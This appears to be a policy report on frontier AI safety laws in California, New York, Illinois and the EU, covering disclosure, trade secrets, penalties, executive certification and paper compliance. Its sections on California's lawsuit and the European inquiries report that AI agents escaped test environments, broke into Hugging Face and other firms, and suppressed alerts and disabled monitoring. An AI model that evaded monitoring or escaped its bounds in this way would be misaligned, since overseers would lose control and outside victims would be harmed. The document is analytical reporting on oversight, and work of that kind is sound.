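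Downar and colleagues (2021) studied a British rule that from 2013 made listed companies state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They measured emissions using verified data from the EU's trading system, which companies had been submitting for years, and compared British companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in their gross profit margins. Britain also introduced an extra carbon charge on power generation in 2013, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two policies.

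American factories began recording emissions for the federal greenhouse gas programme in 2010, and the EPA first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023) found that the factories' emissions fell by 7.9% after publication. The main reason seems to be that managers compared their plants with their competitors', partly because they feared a future law would punish the dirtiest ones.

Disclosure can influence a supplier even when its customers can't switch to another. In Massachusetts, larger water companies had to mail customers a yearly report on contaminants. Bennear and Olmstead (2008) estimated that this requirement reduced the companies' violations of drinking water standards by 30% to 44%.

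These results are better than Ben-Shahar and Schneider's theory suggests, but in each case companies published a number that existing rules already required somebody to measure. None of the studies tests what happens when a company publishes its own description of how it thinks about risk. The effects on mines and emissions were modest. If publication made an AI catastrophe 10% less likely, the reports would be well worth their cost, but most of the danger would remain.

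Published numbers can also lead to worse decisions. After New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients, according to a study that Fung and colleagues cite. Some report cards may also have discouraged surgeons from treating severely ill patients. An AI developer whose customers watched one safety score could similarly train its models to do well on that test and neglect dangers the test doesn't cover.

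### Who could use reports on AI

Ordinary customers have little reason to read a report on catastrophic risk. A nutrition label helps people protect their own health, but switching chatbots doesn't protect a customer from a model that helps terrorists. Business customers are a more promising audience. Fung and colleagues found that safety sheets on workplace chemicals were too complicated for many workers, yet about 30% of employers in one survey had switched to safer chemicals because of the information. A bank that wants AI agents to handle payments has staff who can read a system card, and it would care how often a model ignores its instructions, but the state laws only require summaries about catastrophes.

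Investors responded to news of toxic releases, and the mine study found signs that they also paid attention to safety once it appeared in company reports. They may react differently to AI. A report that a model has become expert at hacking is a warning, but also evidence that the model is very capable, so the developer's shares might go up. American financial regulators also seem unlikely to add AI safety to company accounts soon. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly and scrapping its two-year-old climate disclosure rules (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

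An insurer could charge careless developers more, but to set a price it needs to know how often incidents happen and how much they cost. Without such data, the safest course is to refuse cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard insurance policies in the United States, has offered insurers wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers can't see the incident reports that developers send to California, though they could demand similar information from a developer as a condition of cover.

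Researchers and watchdog groups have read the reports most closely so far. The Midas Project compared GPT-5.3-Codex's system card with OpenAI's framework within days of the model's release. Such groups can make AI reports easier for the public to use, as environmental groups did with the toxics data by making it searchable by postcode. They have no power over developers, so they need a journalist, a customer or an attorney general to act on their findings.

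Rival developers could also be important readers. Tomar's result suggests that companies improve when they can see how they compare with their competitors. An engineer who wants more safety testing has a better argument if a rival's report describes a test that their own company doesn't run. But the comparison can also weaken the engineer's argument if managers discover that their rivals do less.

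State officials get the most information and have the most power to act on it. The history of the toxics inventory suggests that their response may also matter most. Bommasani told CalMatters that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

### What stays secret

The public can read only part of what developers write.

| Document | Who can read it |
| --- | --- |
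| Safety framework and transparency report | Everyone, after the developer's redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Officials; closed to public-records requests in California and New York |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | Everyone, after the developer's redactions |
| State's yearly report on incidents | Everyone, without companies' names in California |

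CalMatters describes the secrecy of incident reports in California, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes it in New York.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A training method clearly qualifies. The fact that a model failed a safety test is harder to classify, since keeping it secret might protect the company's reputation more than its technology. Security is a better reason for withholding some details, such as the exact wording of an attack that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers may also be more candid if they know their reports won't be made public.

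Chemicals regulation shows how widely companies claim confidentiality when they can do so without justifying the claim upfront. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of companies' notices of new chemicals included information they wanted kept confidential. The EPA had to challenge claims one at a time and rarely had the staff to do so. Since 2016 companies have had to justify most claims when they file, and the EPA has had to review many of them. Most claims now expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

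Developers in California currently decide what to redact, and no official has to approve it first. The Toxics Release Inventory was stricter from the start. A factory could withhold the name of a chemical if it explained to the EPA why the name was a trade secret, but it always had to publish the amount. An AI law could likewise list a few facts that developers may never redact, such as which promised tests they ran and whether the model passed a threshold.

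Governments also let outsiders read some sensitive documents without posting them online. American chemical plants must estimate how the worst accident at the site could affect its surroundings. Congress worried that terrorists might use these studies to choose targets, so since 2000 people have been able to read them in federal reading rooms. Visitors can take notes but not copies, and can read the studies for only a limited number of plants each month. AI researchers could read incident reports under similar rules.

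Keeping reports secret also requires the government to secure its own computers. In January 2024 hackers broke into a federal system that held security plans for high-risk chemical plants. The agency in charge found no evidence that the hackers had stolen the plans, but it had to warn the companies of the possibility. A state office that collects descriptions of weaknesses in frontier models would be an equally attractive target.

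### xAI's challenge to California

Courts are considering how much a state can make an AI company reveal, in a case about AB 2013, California's separate law on training data. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline to publish. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company makes three constitutional claims: that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that revealing trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a single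 secret it would have to publish, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains. The free-speech organization behind Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that courts should be more lenient toward laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but this was not enough for an injunction. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November but had not published a decision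 by 28 November, so the law was still in force.

xAI and OpenAI have both published summaries that name only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data. Shen and colleagues had warned that the law would reward vague reports. The case may not settle how much detail the state can demand, because the appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now.

SB 53 is easier to defend against the property claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) also helps the states. Monsanto had challenged parts of the federal pesticide law that let the EPA use and disclose the safety data companies submitted for product approval. The court held that a company has no claim if it hands over data knowing that the government may publish it, but may have one if the government had promised to keep the data secret. A state that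 guarantees confidentiality for incident reports today could therefore owe developers compensation if it publishes them later.

The free-speech claim threatens SB 53 more. A safety framework explains how a company judges risk, which is closer to an opinion than a list of datasets is. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech. In November 2025 it temporarily blocked a law that required companies to publish their climate-related financial risks, but did not block a law that required them to publish emissions figures. If judges keep making this distinction, states will find it easier to require test results than descriptions of a company's approach.

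### One incident, several governments

Suppose that in 2027 a developer loses control of a model it sells across the United States, and someone is injured. The developer would have to report separately to Cal OES, to New York's Department of Financial Services (the state's recipient, according to the law firm Davis Polk), and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. If it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it might also have to report to the AI Office.

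Each office may learn something the others don't. This is a bigger problem than the paperwork, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to fill in four forms. If New York's officials ask a good follow-up question, California's may never see the answer. Chemical regulators had the same problem for decades, because until 2016 the EPA generally could not share companies' confidential data with state officials, even those responsible for the companies' plants.

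*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of the state's financial regulator. Using the existing platform would be quicker than building a new one, and its users already know how to handle companies' confidential information.

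Sharing reports with other states is likely to be difficult. State regulators share a licensing system for mortgage lenders and other financial firms, and federal law keeps records confidential when officials who oversee those industries exchange them through it. California and Illinois send AI reports to emergency agencies, which don't oversee financial firms, so the same protection might not cover AI reports. The states would have to check this before sharing anything sensitive, because a report could lose its legal protection when it is shared.

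Chemicals regulation offers a model for sharing test results across borders. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted each other's chemical safety tests if the laboratory used agreed methods and passed inspections. A company can test a substance once and send the results to every member, but each government still decides whether the substance is safe enough. AI regulators could share test results in the same way once they agree on how to run the tests.

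The state laws also let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own if officials decide it is strict enough. Wilson Sonsini explains that in California and New York this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois would let a federal standard replace more of its law, but the standard would also have to match the state's requirements on risk assessment and outside audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it violates the Illinois Act.

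The federal government has no compulsory incident rule for states to accept yet. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing several agencies to take a more active role in AI risks, but the administration still prefers voluntary cooperation. California can also accept a federal guidance document, so a voluntary scheme might qualify if its reporting standards were as strict as the state's. SB 53 does not require the federal scheme to send reports to California, so if the state accepted one that didn't, its officials might learn of an incident only if federal officials chose to tell them.

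## Penalties and personal responsibility

An official who learns that a developer has broken the rules needs a way to make the breach cost more than it was worth. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual test in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money breaks a rule when:

gain from breaking it > chance of paying the penalty × penalty

### The deterrence sum

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue has promised to run a safety test that would delay its next model by a week. The company takes in about $385 million a week. If it skips the test, it risks a fine of $1 million, the most that California can charge for one violation. With a 10% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is:

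0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

Customers would keep paying for the company's existing models during a week's delay, so it would lose less than a full week's revenue. But even if it lost only 1% of that revenue, or $3.85 million, skipping the test would be far cheaper than running it. Catching more offenders wouldn't help much, since the company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. For the example company, 3% is $600 million:

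0.10 × $600 million = $60 million

A fine of that size would deter the company if the delay cost it less than about 16% of a week's revenue. If the delay cost it the full week's revenue of $385 million, the EU would need a 64% chance of collecting the maximum fine to deter it.

The 10% in these calculations is an assumption, and it has to account for whether somebody notices the breach, whether officials decide to act, and whether they win. In all three American states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties.

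A company may also lose customers and investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Damage to their reputations cost these companies more than seven times as much as their legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about the amount of their legal penalties, which left little sign of a further loss from damaged reputations. Investors and customers seem to punish a company more for cheating them than for harming strangers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, so deterrence may have to depend more on fines.

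### What the AI laws punish

California and New York both penalize a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* penalizes these four failures and also failure to have the yearly audit.

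| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | Same as for the first |
| Missing or false ownership statement | No such filing | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day | No such filing |
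| Who imposes the main penalty | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The European Commission |

A developer that never filed its ownership statement would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 after a year, plus any unpaid fees. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* and the Illinois text allow the state offices to impose this daily fine themselves after a hearing.

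All three states set maximum penalties "per violation" without saying how to count violations. If a developer promised to run a test before every release and skipped it for ten models, a court might find one violation or ten. The example company would need to commit 3,850 violations, each with a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, for its expected penalty to equal a week's revenue.

California's legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million late in the bill's passage, as the California State Assembly recorded. New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the example, even the $10 million fine would have an expected cost of only $1 million.

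The vetoed SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. *California's SB 53*, a comparison of the two bills by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives the limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

California and New York also excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model failed every hacking test, and engineers later find a bug that made the tests impossible to pass. The company would probably be excused if it had checked the testing software in the normal way. If an engineer had warned managers about the bug before the announcement, the company would struggle to argue that the statement was reasonable.

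Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) raised the concern that the act did not seem to protect a developer that files an early incident report in good faith and later corrects it. The amended act answers much of this concern, because it lets developers file amended reports and excuses reasonable mistakes in statements about catastrophic risk. But the exception for mistakes covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its own framework by accident has no such defence, although the size of the fine depends on how serious the violation was.

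### A charge that leaves the duty standing

The EU's carbon market has a simpler penalty: an operator that hands over too few permits pays €100, adjusted for inflation since 2013, for each tonne of emissions its permits don't cover. It must also hand over the missing permits the following year.

A plant that emitted 236,500 tonnes but gave up permits for only 226,500 owes €1 million at the base rate for the missing 10,000 tonnes. It still has to buy 10,000 permits, which would cost €800,000 at €80 each. If the charge replaced the duty to buy the missing permits, every operator would pay the charge as soon as permits cost more than €100. Because the duty remains, the operator saves nothing by waiting unless permits become much cheaper. The European Commission has repeatedly found in its yearly market reports that operators responsible for about 99% of emissions complied.

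This penalty works partly because a registry shows how many permits each operator owes, which leaves officials little to dispute. Some promises in AI frameworks are almost as easy to check. If a developer releases a model without a promised test, a law could charge it for every day the model stays on sale and still require the test. The charge could be a share of the model's daily revenue, so that developers of more profitable models would not be more tempted to skip the test. A late test can't undo harm already done, but the company would lose most of what it gained by skipping the test.

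### Making executives sign

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, and the manager who decided to skip a safety test may already have collected a bonus for releasing early. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to make accounting fraud a personal risk for executives. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls. An executive who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

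Investors' first reaction was mixed. In June 2002, just before Congress passed the act, the SEC ordered the top executives of more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no unusual movement in share prices when companies certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares rose, particularly at banks that were hard for outsiders to judge. A signature may be more informative when outsiders have few other ways to check a company, as with AI developers.

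*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies relied less on accounting judgments to flatter their profits and more on changes to the business itself, such as offering discounts to bring sales forward or cutting research. An executive can honestly certify accounts improved in this way. The study can't isolate the effect of certification, because the act also tightened audits and the Enron scandal had made everyone more careful.

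The threat of prison has been hard to carry out. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. The company had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

California considered a similar rule for AI. An early draft of SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. A later draft replaced this with a statement of compliance submitted to the attorney general.

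An executive could reasonably certify that the company had run every test in its framework, that the published results were complete, and that staff had searched for reportable incidents. An executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be certifying an opinion, because safety has no detailed rules like the ones accountants use to decide what counts as revenue. Before signing, a cautious executive would ask the heads of testing and security to sign for their own parts of the report, as many finance chiefs do, so someone would have to check for missing tests before the release.

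The phrase "to their knowledge" leaves a loophole, because an executive may avoid finding out about problems. A law could partly close it by requiring executives to make specified checks. It could also allow civil fines on individuals, which are easier to impose than prison sentences. In 2018, British regulators did not need a criminal conviction to fine Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

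Regulators have tried personal certification at a technology company. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company accepted an order to keep them. The commission found that Facebook had violated the order and in 2019 obtained a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. A new order required the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was following a privacy programme, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties.

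### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring while failing to follow its internal policies.

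Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint notes that in October the company reported finding internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

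OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers have disclosed similar break-ins. Those disclosures may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI promised to do more than it did.

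The complaint's two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which is specific to AI. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. State officials had said that the attack did not meet the act's definition of a reportable incident. To win a false-statement claim under the act, Bonta would have had to connect OpenAI's promises to a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A breach of internal policy counts under SB 53 only if the policy is part of the published framework. The act also provides for a fine but doesn't mention court orders requiring a company to change how it tests its models.

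The older laws avoid these problems. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a misleading promise about security can violate it. Xinhua reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay restitution and surrender any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

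The maximum of $2,500 per violation is a tiny fraction of SB 53's $1 million, but the total can be much larger because a court may count every misleading message as a violation. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts used a rate of $1,250 per violation, and in 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties. If a court counted one violation for each of 200,000 customers who relied on a false promise, each OpenAI defendant could owe up to $500 million.

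A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Bonta argues that unsafe AI testing endangers everyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. Californian counties and cities sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for promoting lead paint, won, and settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought the state had applied the law too broadly. OpenAI can argue that its agents broke into particular companies, and that the danger to the wider public hasn't materialized. The lead paint case also took 19 years, and even if this one takes only three, OpenAI's testing methods will have changed many times before it ends.

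Bonta repeated in his newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claim.

### The first European cases

The European Commission may soon open its own investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it asked both companies for information about their agents' break-ins and whether any victims were in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or be delayed until January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

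Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, because both companies' models escaped during tests and the Act exempts research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August. The companies could also argue that the Commission can't punish earlier conduct, even though the duties were already in force.

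A company's replies to information requests may matter as much as the attacks. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces the same 3% maximum fine as one that breaks the rules themselves. California's attorney general, by contrast, has had to use a lawsuit to complain about OpenAI's answers.

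Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The procedural rules have been in force only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so nobody knows how long a case will take. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Large EU fines can take many years to settle. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for unfair competition, and judges annulled that fine in 2022.

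### Why it is safest to promise little

Punishing a developer for breaking its own plan gives it a reason to write a weaker one. Suppose a careful developer makes 50 precise promises a year and has a 2% chance of accidentally breaking each, so it can expect one breach a year. If its lawyers cut the list to five promises, it can expect one breach every ten years, though its models may be no safer.

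With a $1 million fine and a 10% chance of paying it, the shorter list of promises saves the developer only about $90,000 a year. If a state raised its maximum fine to $600 million and still punished accidental breaches, the saving would be $54 million. A larger fine therefore gives a developer more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to avoid making them. The EU reduces the incentive to avoid promises by fining only intentional or negligent breaches and by imposing requirements beyond those in the developer's own plan.

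A vague safety framework is weak evidence that a developer fears fines, because developers have other reasons to avoid firm commitments. In April 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The most direct remedy is a law that sets the minimum contents of a framework. A developer could then no longer escape a penalty by leaving out its tests and trigger scores, so larger fines would be safer to introduce.

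Prosecutors could also be more lenient with developers that report their failures than with those that hide them. Since 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of its fines for many companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it within 21 days and fix it promptly. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The state AI laws already let courts set fines according to severity, so attorneys general could announce a similar policy without new legislation. A developer that missed a test might then pay almost nothing if it reported the lapse the next week, but would face the maximum fine if it concealed it.

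A third option is to separate ambitious promises from the legal minimum. Developers would be fined for missing the minimum, but for promises beyond it they would only have to report each year which ones they had kept. They could be punished for a false report but not for admitting a failure. Developers could then make ambitious promises without giving the state grounds for a case against them if they fell short, and readers would still learn of the failures. New York's AI office could require these yearly reports by regulation, but removing the penalty for breaking the more ambitious promises would take a new law, since the RAISE Act punishes any failure to comply with the framework.

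## Telling real compliance from paperwork

A developer's annual report on the commitments it kept is useful only if keeping them changed what someone at the company did. Sociologists have studied organisations that follow a rule on paper without changing how they work, and in many of these cases nobody lied.

### Why organisations adopt policies that don't touch their work

The classic explanation comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977). An organisation needs the confidence of outsiders such as funders, customers and governments, and can win it by adopting the departments and procedures they consider proper, whether or not these help with the work. But following general procedures closely gets in the way of specific tasks, and different outsiders may want incompatible things. If managers inspected the work strictly, they would only create a public record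 of the inconsistencies. They therefore practise what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling: they keep the official structure, let staff work as they think best, and avoid looking too closely at the gap.

The signs of decoupling are vague goals, ceremonial inspections, and missing data on results. "Institutionalized Organizations" (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the example of hospitals, which it says "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Staff and outsiders sustain the arrangement by assuming good faith and politely overlooking anything odd.

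Decoupling is harder when outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and officials can inspect every car a factory makes, whereas it is difficult to discredit a high school graduate. A frontier developer's customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but few can tell whether its safety testing was any good, so the safety work could diverge from the company's promises for years.

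Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, extended the argument to courts in her 2016 book *Working Law*. American civil rights law forbids discrimination at work but doesn't specify what employers must do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies and complaint procedures, which spread until most people thought of them as compliance. Judges then began to treat having a complaint procedure as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether it worked, so employers had in effect helped to write the law that bound them. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of the book, the resulting practices "do little to change discrimination on the ground".

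Edelman and four colleagues tested the claim about judges in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time, especially when the plaintiff had little power or the case depended on something hard to observe.

*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's ideas to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries. Frontier AI meets all three, since California asks developers how they "approach" a risk, there is no agreed unit of safety, and law firms advise developers on what to write. If judges come to accept a developer's published framework as proof of reasonable care, developers will have set the standard for their own conduct.

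Auditors can make the problem worse. Power argues in *The Audit Society* that the demand for audits has outgrown what auditors can deliver. Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they check its internal control system instead. The organisation then improves whatever the auditors read, and chooses measures of success that are easy to audit. Power concludes that efficiency "is not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself" (quoted in *In checking, we trust*, Times Higher Education).

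Checking a company's systems can still be useful even if Power is right, since audits of financial controls seem to have caught faults that managers missed. The danger is greatest when nobody also checks the results. The engineers in Gujarat checked results by measuring the factories' smoke again.

### When firms keep their word

These theories explain how paper compliance can arise, but not how common it is. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under the EPA policy that reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants later improved their compliance.

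Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when the plants had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. The researchers concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

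Close surveillance helped and explicit threats didn't. One explanation is that a company that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, while one that volunteers is more likely to mean it, and regular inspection then keeps it to its promise. Volunteers may also have been better run from the start, which the study can't fully rule out. If the pattern holds for AI, developers that wrote safety frameworks before any law required them should keep their promises better than those that wrote one only to avoid a fine, so regulators should spend more of their time on the second group.

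Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese companies certified to a standard from ISO, the international standards body. They found that how closely a company followed the standard depended partly on whether its customers monitored it and would punish lapses. A buyer therefore couldn't tell from the certificate alone how closely a company complied.

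Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 is closer to the AI laws because it requires a published document. Companies with a yearly turnover of at least £36 million must describe what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. The Act suggests subjects to cover but doesn't require any of them, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing.

Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss reviewed the UK's Modern Slavery Act for the government in 2019. They cited an estimate that about 40% of the companies required to publish a statement under the Act were not complying at all, and said that others treated the statement as a box to tick. The estimate was uncertain because the government had no list of the companies covered. The government had also never penalised anyone for failing to comply.

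A published statement is also weak evidence of conditions in the factories. The fashion company Boohoo had published statements under the Act before July 2020, when the *Sunday Times* reported that workers making its clothes in Leicester could expect as little as £3.50 an hour, against a minimum wage of £8.72. Alison Levitt, a barrister Boohoo hired to investigate, found that the allegations about its Leicester suppliers were substantially true.

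Since 2014, the American rule on conflict minerals has required companies that report to the SEC and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold to investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where mines were financing armed groups. The Government Accountability Office examined a random sample of the 1,321 filings from the first year and estimated that 67% of the companies could not determine where their minerals came from. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, analysed the first filings of more than 1,300 companies and found that almost 80% could not determine the origin and only 1% could declare their products conflict-free with any certainty.

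Many of these answers were honest, since a phone company may be half a dozen suppliers away from a mine. They were also more useful than a statement that the company "takes human rights seriously", because readers learned how little companies knew. Having to answer again may have helped companies learn more. The Government Accountability Office estimated that the share of companies that could say whether their minerals came from the region rose from 30% in 2014 to 49% in 2015.

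But better records were meant to weaken the armed groups, and a regulator who saw steady progress in the filings couldn't tell from them whether that had happened. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, estimated that the law made battles 44% more frequent in Congolese territories with an average number of gold mines. The Congolese government also suspended mining in the region for several months, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the American law alone.

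### Have AI companies kept their promises?

The broadest study, by Wang and colleagues, scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments and found that the average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. Such scores can easily mislead. Companies did best on watermarking, which marks audio and images as AI-generated, with an average of 92%. But half of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark and mostly received full marks. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still good, but readers couldn't tell from the 92% average which companies had nothing to watermark.

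All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Wang and colleagues also disagreed with some companies' claims of success. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not state that these covered its AI systems.

The commitments' vague wording made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and at first agreed on only 76%. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

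One company's score can also change an average substantially. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, while the main text gives 22.9%. Palantir's score accounts for the entire difference. The introduction lists Palantir among the companies at zero, but the results table gives it 100%.

The most recent assessment is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

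The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Weakened pledges also make compliance harder to measure, because a company that weakens a promise and then keeps the new version will have a perfect record. A scorer should therefore also judge the company against the wording that applied at the start of the year.

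Both assessments rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and can't easily tell poor transparency from poor safety. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but only five of the nine replied. Companies can also raise their scores by publishing a policy they already had or one they don't follow.

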